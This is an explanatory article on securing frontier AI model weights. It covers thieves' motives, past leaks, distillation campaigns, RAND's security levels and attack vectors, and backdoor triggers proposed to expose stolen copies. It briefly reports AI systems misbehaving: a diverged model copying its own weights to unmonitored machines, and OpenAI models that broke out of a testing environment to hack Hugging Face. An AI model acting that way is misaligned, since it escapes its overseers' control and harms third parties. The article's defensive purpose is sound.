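# Protecting frontier AI model weights from theft, and the proposal to deter thieves with planted backdoors

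## What model weights are and what a thief gains from them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that a computer adjusts while the model learns, and together with the code that runs them, they make up the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable systems, known as frontier models, under their own control and sell access over the internet. Someone who copied the weights could run the same model elsewhere, out of the owner's sight and without having paid to develop it. Protecting weights takes ordinary computer security, some special hardware and, increasingly, company promises and law. A more disputed proposal aims to deter thieves by changing the weights themselves, so that a stolen copy would reveal its origin, stop working or spoil the thief's work.

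### How a training run becomes a file

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The code converts the tokens of a question into lists of numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Using a finished model this way is called inference, and the layout of the calculation is called the architecture.

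The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. A training program takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely. Thousands of chips repeat this over an enormous body of text. Shorter rounds of training then teach the model to hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning costs very little compared with the original training run.

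Training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated 78 million dollars, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly 200 million, according to Sella Nevo, who led a study of weight security at the American research organisation RAND (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Nevo also said that running a language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, the GPT-4 training budget would pay for about 16 trillion tokens of answers. These figures are now old, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions.

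All that spending ends in a file, and the size of the file is easy to work out. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes. For a model with one trillion weights:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

Rounding every weight in a trillion-weight model from 2 bytes to 1 shrinks the file from 2 terabytes to 1, often with little loss of quality. Either version fits on a portable hard drive. The research organisation Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at about a trillion weights. The investor Tunguz gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, which another Chinese company, Moonshot, released in July 2026. That model would take up 5.6 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight, or 2.8 at 1 byte. Copying such a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice that a second one exists.

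### What the thief still has to supply

The file does nothing until someone runs it, and a model this large does not fit on one chip. With chips that have 80 gigabytes of memory each, holding 2 terabytes of weights takes 25 of them, before counting the memory the calculation uses. The thief also needs people who can get all this working, and serving code, the software that splits the model across chips and feeds it many users' questions at once. Electricity and hardware are ongoing expenses. Researchers at the security company Symantec say in Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) that running a model always costs somebody money.

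Sources disagree about whether the thief must also find out the architecture. Nevo thinks it cannot always be fully inferred from the weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of motives that he describes as hasty, Banerjee says the weights do reveal it. A reader commenting on his post is probably right that it depends on how the developer saved the file. A bare list of numbers reveals little about the architecture, whereas a saved model object, with its parts named and in order, reveals a lot. Nevo regards the architecture, the remaining computing costs and the know-how for deployment as minor obstacles compared with producing the weights. That seems right for a state or a large company, but needing 25 data-centre chips is a real obstacle for a lone criminal.

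The file does not contain the training code, the failed experiments or the methods that the developer's researchers worked out along the way, and the only training data in it is the scraps that the model has memorised. A thief with only the weights therefore has a finished product but little idea of how to make the next one. Banerjee notes that if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief might get trade secrets by asking the model, but doubts that current models know much of this kind. Banerjee also concedes that an intruder who reached the weights has probably taken many of the company's research secrets on the way, so the limits of the file may matter less in a real theft.

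### Why someone would want the file

Nevo worries most about thieves who want to misuse the model. When a model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can watch what customers do with it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, and banned and reported their accounts. A developer can't monitor a stolen copy or ban its users. The refusals trained into the model do not last long either because, as Nevo says, anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals by fine-tuning. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once a user has the weights. He was speaking about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for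 anyone to download.

A thief may also want a model that the public cannot use. Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, and they never release some models. Banerjee imagines a future system, GPT-8, that makes OpenAI's AI research go five times faster. A country that was behind could steal it, use it in its own laboratories and perhaps pull ahead. He thinks an unreleased model that didn't speed up research in this way would be less valuable to steal.

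A thief could also use such a model for cyber operations and espionage, and events in December 2026 made this use less hypothetical. Anthropic had just announced that unreleased Claude models had helped it find a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems on which encryption relies, as WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported. The company said that nobody could turn the findings into a practical attack at present. Days later the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting encryption in current use. A US official said that this warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which adds that the significance of the companies' findings is unclear. American agencies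 jointly said that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Intelligence services would still have reason to want a model that finds new weaknesses in encryption, and to have it before anyone else. Some may already be storing encrypted traffic that they hope to read one day, as ProtoThema notes.

Selling the file is a weaker motive than the possible price implies. Banerjee supposes that a state might pay $100 million or more, but he expects the only buyers to be countries racing to build AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Those countries would learn little from the file about how to train a successor, and they can already download models that are only a few months behind.

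A thief might also publish the weights because they believe powerful AI should belong to everyone. Banerjee thinks this could appeal to activist hackers, though he doubts that many of them could carry out the theft. A state would have little reason to publish the weights, because doing so would give them to every rival and reveal who stole them. For everybody else, publication is the worst outcome because nobody can recall the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the open release of models with dangerous capabilities as a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse, and a leak would carry the same risk.

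Banerjee's list includes the possibility that a model whose aims have diverged from its developer's will copy its own weights to machines that nobody monitors.

### Why reselling access is a poor business

Banerjee argues that selling access to a stolen model through a website makes little economic sense. The thief avoids the cost of training but must still pay for chips and power to run the model, and the original developer has the advantage of scale. He doubts that even Russia could match OpenAI's prices, since Russia lacks the chips. Stealing an unreleased model would help only briefly, because the developer could release it and undercut the thief, though he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy might slow that down. Customers who only want a low price can also use open-weight models, which any company with chips can host without stealing anything. The developer could also test a public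 service and recognise its own model.

Criminals who want to use AI at someone else's expense find it easier to steal access to a model than to steal its weights. Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it received more than 127,000 outside requests during the monitoring period. Most were attempts to find model servers, use stolen access keys or locate exposed configuration files. Help Net Security reports that one group sent the decoy its full instructions for an automated hacking campaign. With stolen access, these criminals get a working model, the victim pays for the computing, and no one has to move terabytes of data, so the weights would be more trouble to them than they are worth.

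### How fast a stolen model loses value

A stolen model is valuable only to the extent that it outperforms models the thief could have downloaded for free. The thief's advantage therefore lasts, at most, roughly as long as it takes the best open-weight models to catch up with the best closed ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The test favors open models, since it counts one as having caught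 up if it wins in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. Requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher raises the lag to six months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so there is no sign here that open models are catching up in overall ability.

The true lag may well be longer. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers could not have prepared for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applied to Epoch's main figure, that would mean nearly eight months. A lag in months can also hide a large difference in scores. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal project by yaroslavvb, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index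 in June 2026, equal to a closed model from 3.4 months before. By then, the best closed model had reached 60.

AISI found that open models trail the closed frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. It also includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Together, these suggest that a thief who steals a model on the day of its release gains a lead of between four and eight months over a free download, minus the time it takes to get the stolen model running.

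An unreleased model is worth more to a thief because it gives a longer lead over open-weight models. Suppose a developer holds a model back for three months and open-weight models catch up four months after release. A thief who takes the model as soon as training ends has a seven-month lead, while one who takes it three months after release has a one-month lead. Epoch's figure is of very little use for estimating the lead if the developer never releases the model, since the index covers only models with enough public test results, and the leading companies do not always release their best.

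Nevo thought in 2024 that a theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Given the free models available in 2026, that looks too high for a released model, although it could still be true of an unreleased one that speeds up research. His other point holds however few months a thief gains. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one, though by then everybody else may be better prepared. AISI treats the lag of open models as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread without safeguards. A theft cuts that period short, and defenders won't know this if nobody notices the theft.

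### Backdoors, triggers and integrity

In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a system. In machine learning, the word refers more narrowly to hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model answers as it otherwise would, so routine testing is unlikely to reveal the behaviour.

A backdoor's trigger is whatever sets it off, such as a phrase in the user's question or the circumstances in which the model is running. For example, a developer could train a model to reply with only the name of a garden bird whenever it reads the words "violet teapot harbour". No one would type that by accident, and the backdoor leaves no user worse off. Banerjee suggests using a secret passphrase like this to prove theft. If a suspicious service appears online, the developer enters the phrase and checks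 whether the service replies with the bird's name.

Integrity is the assurance that nobody has secretly altered a model. Nevo distinguishes it from confidentiality, the assurance that nobody has stolen the model. A company can lose one without the other, because a thief can copy the weights without changing the original, and an insider can plant a backdoor without taking anything. Developers can guard against later tampering by digitally signing the finished file and checking it against the signature, but this check won't reveal a backdoor planted during training, before the file was signed.

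## Who might steal weights, and what is known of past attempts

No theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI research advised by experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The public accusations of 2026 mostly concern copying a model by asking it questions rather than stealing its weights. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were vulnerable to state hackers. Two accounts of that report, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* and Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, describe weak defences but no theft, and Reuters could not verify the claims of weak defences. Congressman Ro Khanna wrote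 to AI companies on 30 September 2026, and any answers they publish would be better evidence than anonymous briefings to newspapers.

### The nearest cases

All known leaks of model weights so far probably came through people who had permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan. The poster was presumably a researcher Meta had approved, or someone who got the files from one. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating, and that July the company released the next version for almost anyone to download.

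A model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked in much the same way in January 2024. An anonymous user posted it under the name miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that it was a compressed copy of an old model. Neither LLaMA nor the Mistral model was the most capable system at the time.

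Whether these leaks count as thefts depends partly on how theft is defined. In both cases, someone passed on weights in breach of the terms under which the owner had shared them. Bengio and colleagues write of "theft or leakage", and their finding that there is no confirmed theft holds only if leaks are not counted as thefts.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. According to the report, the hacker did not reach the systems that held the models, and is not known to have taken any weights. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They told their staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI.

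Linwei Ding's case is the only one of these that ended in a conviction. Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded thousands of pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The documents described the chips and networking hardware in Google's data centres and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one model. They would have helped a company train its own models, but they did not include the weights of Google's models.

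### Why silence is weak evidence

According to the indictment, Google did not discover Ding's uploads until December 2023, 19 months after they began. If a company with Google's resources can take that long to notice an employee copying documents, another company could take as long to notice that its weights had been copied. A state that had stolen a model would gain nothing by announcing it, and could run the copy in a closed facility where no outsider would query it. The owner might also discover the theft and not disclose it. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the breach of its forum for over a year, and a company whose main asset had been stolen would have stronger commercial reasons for silence.

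Some invented numbers show how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. Suppose they also think that the public would have heard about such a theft by now in 30% of cases. Then:

chance of a theft and silence = 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14

chance of no theft and silence = 0.80 × 1.00 = 0.80

chance of a theft, given the silence = 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.80) ≈ 0.15

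Hearing nothing lowers the estimate from 20% to about 15%. If the public would have heard in 90% of cases, the estimate falls to about 2%. A figure near 90% is reasonable for activists who want to publish the weights, or for criminals who want attention for a ransom demand. So the silence is decent evidence that activists have not taken a leading model, but poor evidence that intelligence services have not.

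### Why China has more reason to steal than before

Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission in April that China's reasons to steal American AI had been limited until recently but were growing. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, said the leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. Anthropic had not released Mythos, its model known for finding software weaknesses, to the public, so China could not buy an account to test it and would have to steal the model to learn what it could do.

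The companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software weaknesses that their models have found. An intelligence service would want such a list even without the model, and an intruder who came for the list might find a way to the weights too. Lohn thinks the companies are inexperienced targets. Many are young, few have faced a serious espionage campaign, and their business depends on giving enormous numbers of people access to their technology.

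Lohn still describes China's incentives as mixed. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable AI whatever the cost, while China wants its models to reach as many users as possible and can achieve this with free models that are good enough. China also blocks American AI services. By the time of his testimony, it had bought none of the AI chips made available when the US loosened its controls, although Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips.

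Beijing may also distrust a foreign model. Lohn points to research showing that as few as 250 training documents can plant a trigger, and to a recent leak of Anthropic's code, which contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. The proposed backdoors in weights are meant to exploit this distrust, which evidently already exists.

The motive Lohn saw for stealing Mythos may have faded quickly. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), an American developer reported in September that a free model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. By September, China had much less need to steal Mythos Preview for its hacking ability, though Lohn's argument will apply to whatever American companies hold back next.

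### Insiders and criminals

A foreign state could steal weights with an insider's help. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already at both companies. He also said that the companies vet their staff far less than defence contractors do. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim about spies irresponsible, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

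Coxon gave no evidence for his figure, so it is worth little as a measurement. It also invites suspicion of many people. Antena 3 notes that, according to the research group MacroPolo, researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States. Coxon's complaint about vetting is more useful because it doesn't depend on whether any spy is there now. Gupta reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. The company added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level of protection.

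Insiders also have motives unrelated to China. Ding was building a company, and the person who leaked Mistral's model was, according to Mensch, just too keen. An employee might also take weights out of anger at an employer or a belief that everyone should have them, and would not need to get past the internet-facing defences. The public record probably overstates the share of thefts committed by insiders, because a file posted online is a visible leak, and a company can search its own employees' activity more easily than it can trace a foreign agency's.

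Criminal gangs are less likely thieves for now. The security reviews that Gupta describes suggest that OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections can deter criminals, and a gang with the weights would struggle to run them or find a buyer. Extortion would suit a gang better, since it could demand money for not publishing the weights and would not need chips to run them. The owner could not check that the gang had deleted its copies after being paid, which is a reason not to pay, but companies pay ransoms for other stolen data despite the same problem. Gangs might also bribe an employee to avoid most of the technical difficulty of the theft.

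Recent incidents suggest that AI lets an attacker attempt many more intrusions with fewer skilled people. In July 2026 OpenAI said that two of its own models had hacked Hugging Face (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue*, 2026). They had broken out of a testing environment to do it, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). The House Committee on Homeland Security relates that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn, reportedly with a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Lohn explains that defenders usually put up many layers of protection and accept that each has holes, because a human intruder is unlikely to get through all of them, but an AI system can keep probing until it learns where the holes are. In April he thought that AI's boost to Chinese hacking was still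 more hypothetical than real, a judgement that now looks a little dated. Nobody has reported that any of these intruders took a frontier model's weights, and a well-guarded store of weights should be a harder target than a bank's network.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do it legitimately, such as to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways a company can distill a rival's model without permission. It can ask the model for large numbers of worked examples and train on them. It can trick the model into revealing the step-by-step reasoning behind its answers, which many American developers hide for this reason. It can use the model to remove errors and duplicates from its own training data. Finally,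 it can have the rival's model grade its own model's attempts at hard tasks, such as rewriting a large program in another computer language, and then train its own model to reinforce whatever earned good grades.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for American sanctions. DeepSeek used Claude mainly to grade answers, while Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on its ability to use tools and carry out long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched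 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The next campaign Anthropic disclosed was larger. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it said operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that the operators mostly sought Claude's skills in software engineering and in reasoning through long tasks.

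Dividing these figures helps to explain why such campaigns are hard to stop:

28,800,000 exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts = 1,152 exchanges per account

1,152 exchanges ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

Many honest customers use Claude more than 26 times a day, so the volume from a typical account would not have stood out. The developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike. The operators make this harder by mixing in unrelated requests, and in the February campaigns they replaced banned accounts within hours. They may not need accounts if they can buy other people's conversations with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as hard to close.

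The US government has taken up the companies' accusations. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, which the House Committee on Homeland Security drew on for a November report. The report says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which are chains of intermediaries that hide a user's identity.

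The Chinese side has said little in response. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted industry experts who thought American lawmakers had a political agenda, but they were discussing an inquiry into the food delivery company's use of Chinese models, not distillation. Martindale reports that China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to hold back its models. None of these responses addresses the detailed claims about accounts and dates, but outsiders can't check those claims because the evidence is in Anthropic's own records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

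Other sources offer some support for these claims. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described similar activity but did not name those responsible. CNAS quotes a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who said Chinese AI companies must give up their "reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation. It seems very likely that large distillation campaigns took place, but it is much less certain how much they improved the resulting models.

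### Whether distillation makes theft unnecessary

If a company can learn what it needs from a model's answers, it may have no reason to risk stealing the weights. Osmonbekov (2026) describes Alibaba's alleged method as a cheaper way to close the gap than stealing servers or smuggling chips. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. At Nevo's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens for running a language model, they would cost between 0.75 and 2 million dollars. Even at ten times that price, the total would be far less than the cost of training a frontier model. The legal risk has also been low because, according to Lohn, it is unclear whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage forbid distillation.

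The volume was also large enough to matter, though CNAS exaggerates when it says that a third of the extracted tokens would exceed one set of examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 model by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI put that set at 6.4 billion tokens, and a third of Lambert's estimate is 50 to 133 billion, or about 8 to 21 times as many. DeepSeek's own share was probably smaller than a third, because MiniMax made most of the exchanges. Still, even a few times as much material as the R1 set could help considerably if it came from a stronger model.

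Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation helped them. CNAS explains that measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled material, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is inconclusive, because Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, which could be a result of distillation or of developers putting more effort into commercially valuable skills. CNAS argues that well-run companies in a very competitive market would not keep distilling if it did not benefit them. This is a fair argument that distillation gives them something, but it does not show that they get anything close to the original model.

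Distillation does not appear to have closed the gap between Chinese and American models. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, even though at least some distillation was already going on. A company that distils also needs enough chips to train a new model, whereas a thief with the weights needs only enough to run the stolen one. This difference matters because China is short of chips. Distillation also takes time, because the company has to collect its rival's answers and then train on them while the rival keeps improving.

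A bigger problem with the argument is that distillation requires access to a model's answers. An outsider therefore can't distill a model that the developer keeps for its own staff, the kind a state would most want to steal. CNAS itself lists industrial espionage and distillation as separate parts of China's effort to catch up, which would make little sense if distillation had replaced espionage.

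Distillation therefore probably reduces the temptation to steal models that are already on sale, but has little effect on the temptation to steal unreleased ones. It may even increase that temptation if developers respond by withholding their best models from suspicious customers, because this makes the models harder to distil and leaves anyone who wants them with fewer options besides stealing the weights.

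## Routes of attack and the five security levels

To steal a model that its developer has not released, a thief must get the file that holds its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the fullest public study of how that might happen, sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 ways to get closer to a set of weights, and describes a level of protection to match each class, from SL1 to SL5. The levels have since become common shorthand for how well a developer guards its models. The study covers only theft and copying, not secret changes to a model or what an owner can do to limit the harm after a copy is stolen.

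### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity", and defines them by the resources behind a single operation. A state can therefore fall into more than one class, depending on how high a priority it gives each target.

OC1 covers amateurs, as well as more skilled hackers who attack thousands of systems at random. OC2 covers a professional hacker making a moderate effort, or a strong group with only a passing interest in the target. OC3 covers the best-known criminal gangs, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the routine operations of leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 of them a year. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 people with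 expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

In this scheme, each class can do whatever the classes below it can. This simplification fits employees badly. An angry engineer may be a poor hacker and still have access that a foreign agency would need months to obtain. RAND put employees in the same class as criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, even though some of the defences differ.

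### Thirty-eight ways in

Each of RAND's attack vectors is a step, such as stealing a password or bribing a technician, and a real theft would probably combine several. RAND listed a vector if it had a known real-world case, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are still secret. The vectors fall into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
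|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer. A fix had existed for more than two years. |
| Stealing passwords and other credentials | 4 | In 2022 a hacker got into Uber's internal systems by deceiving someone who had access. |
| Undermining the access system itself | 4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and weakened the encryption in its machines. |
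| Going around the main defences | 3 | In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data. |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Researchers worked out part of the weights of several OpenAI models by using ordinary customer access. |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Over 15 years, 17 families of malicious software crossed into disconnected networks on USB devices. |
| Physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as night cleaners planted devices that recorded typing at a bank in London. |
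| Supply chain | 3 | Hackers reached the retailer Target through the company that serviced its heating and ventilation. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A spy poses as a professional contact and wins over an engineer. |

The Microsoft case suggests that a large file size is not enough to keep a model safe. An access token gave permission to far more data than Microsoft intended, which exposed 38 terabytes, the size of 19 copies of a 2-terabyte model, without anyone having to break in.

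RAND asked its experts to rate how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming one operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An operation counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals and employees could ignore those eight.

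RAND's comments on individual attack vectors suggest which attacks criminals can carry out and which are largely limited to states. Even amateurs can send deceptive emails on an enormous scale. A gang with money can buy a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Probably only a few states can break an encryption method that everyone relies on, and seizing a data centre by force takes an army or an exceptionally large criminal organisation.

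States can also collect zero-days in bulk. Chinese law, for example, requires people who find such flaws to tell the government before they tell the software's maker. Because defenders rely on overlapping safeguards, an attacker with two zero-days may get through one safeguard and be caught by the next. An attacker with 50 may be able to defeat the monitoring software as well.

A low score is less comforting than it looks, because it applies to a single operation. Suppose each operation has a 10% chance of success, and attackers make 20 independent attempts:

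chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about what the weaker attackers could do. They disagreed much more about states, physical break-ins, suppliers and human spies, and especially sharply about side channels, which are signals such as heat, sound or radio emissions that reveal what a computer is doing. Most agreed that there was large uncertainty about attacks specific to AI.

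### What each level adds

Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND generally put a measure in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack vector it guards against.

SL1 should keep out amateurs. A company can do most of what this level requires by using modern cloud services properly. It encrypts the weights as best it can, limits and records who uses them, asks staff for proof of identity besides a password, and updates its software fairly often. RAND advises companies at this stage to rely on existing security products, because companies that build their own are more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to fix old ones.

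At SL2, the company should be able to stop most professional attackers looking for an easy target. Weights now stay on servers and off laptops. The company keeps track of every copy on its network, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system, guards its data centres and has outsiders review its security. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a company at this level.

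SL3 is meant to stop insiders and criminal syndicates. The company moves the weights into central storage and cuts the number of people with access. The people who still have access use the model through a hardened interface, a small and heavily checked program that makes the weights hard to copy. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval.

SL3 also calls for an insider-threat programme. Under the American government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on, security, legal and personnel staff look together for warning signs, such as long-running conflicts with colleagues and odd behaviour on the network. Using personnel records this way raises serious privacy concerns, according to the guidance. The company also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems (red-teaming). RAND wants this team to see the designs and code, and to play the part of a dishonest employee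 as well as an outsider.

SL4 is for companies that expect routine attacks by the best state hackers. Since these attackers may know about many flaws in any software, the company builds its most important safeguards into hardware. They include limits on how fast data can leave and confidential computing, which protects the weights while chips are using them. Staff can't bring unauthorised devices near the weights, and the company occasionally tests employees' integrity. It also vets its investors and lets the security team veto decisions that would trade security for other goals.

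SL5 is RAND's level for defending against a state's top-priority operations. Apart from the copies that serve users, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, and nobody visits them unsupervised. The company makes its own hardware and software or gets them from extremely reliable suppliers. It protects its executives and anyone who handles sensitive material. If a critical system fails, engineers may not connect an outside device to find the fault, even if this prolongs the outage.

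RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through any one layer:

two layers: 0.2² = 4%

four layers: 0.2⁴ = 0.16%

eight layers: 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.0003%

These figures hold only if the layers are independent. RAND's interviewees described organisations in which a few people, sometimes in the legal department, had emergency access to all the encryption keys. If an attacker has a 1% chance of recruiting someone who can open every layer, the overall risk is at least 1% however many layers there are. Identifying these people and removing their access probably does more good than adding a ninth layer.

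### One file from training to use

A model's weights need protection before training is finished. During training, the computers regularly save a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. For a trillion-weight model with a 2-terabyte file, fifty checkpoints would take up at least 100 terabytes, and the last few may be nearly as good as the finished model. RAND lists leftover checkpoints among the extra copies that security teams forget. The main protection against their theft is tracking every copy, as SL2 requires.

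The training cluster also runs a lot of code that the developer did not write. A malicious package once added to a pre-release version of PyTorch, a popular tool for training models, stole sensitive data from the computers that installed it. SL3 therefore minimizes outside code in any program that accesses the weights, and SL4 allows only approved software to run.

When training ends, the finished file goes into storage. Encryption makes a copy useless to anyone without the key, but this also makes the key a target. A common type of key is only 32 bytes long:

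2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 32 bytes = 62,500,000,000

The encrypted model file is more than 60 billion times the size of its key, so a side channel far too slow to leak the model could leak the key in moments. The thief would still need the encrypted file, perhaps from a badly guarded backup. The company therefore needs SL2's dedicated key system as well as SL3's central storage and shared approval. At SL5 there is no fallback for recovering a key, which closes one more route for the thief but means the company could lock itself out.

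The weights are hardest to protect on the inference servers, because the chips there need them in usable form and customers send requests over the internet. The hardened interface should accept only questions and return only answers, with SL4's hardware limits and confidential computing as further protection. RAND exempts these servers from SL5's total isolation, and says that developers need new devices before they can serve customers at that level. So even a company that followed the SL5 benchmark would have its weakest protection around the copies it uses to serve customers.

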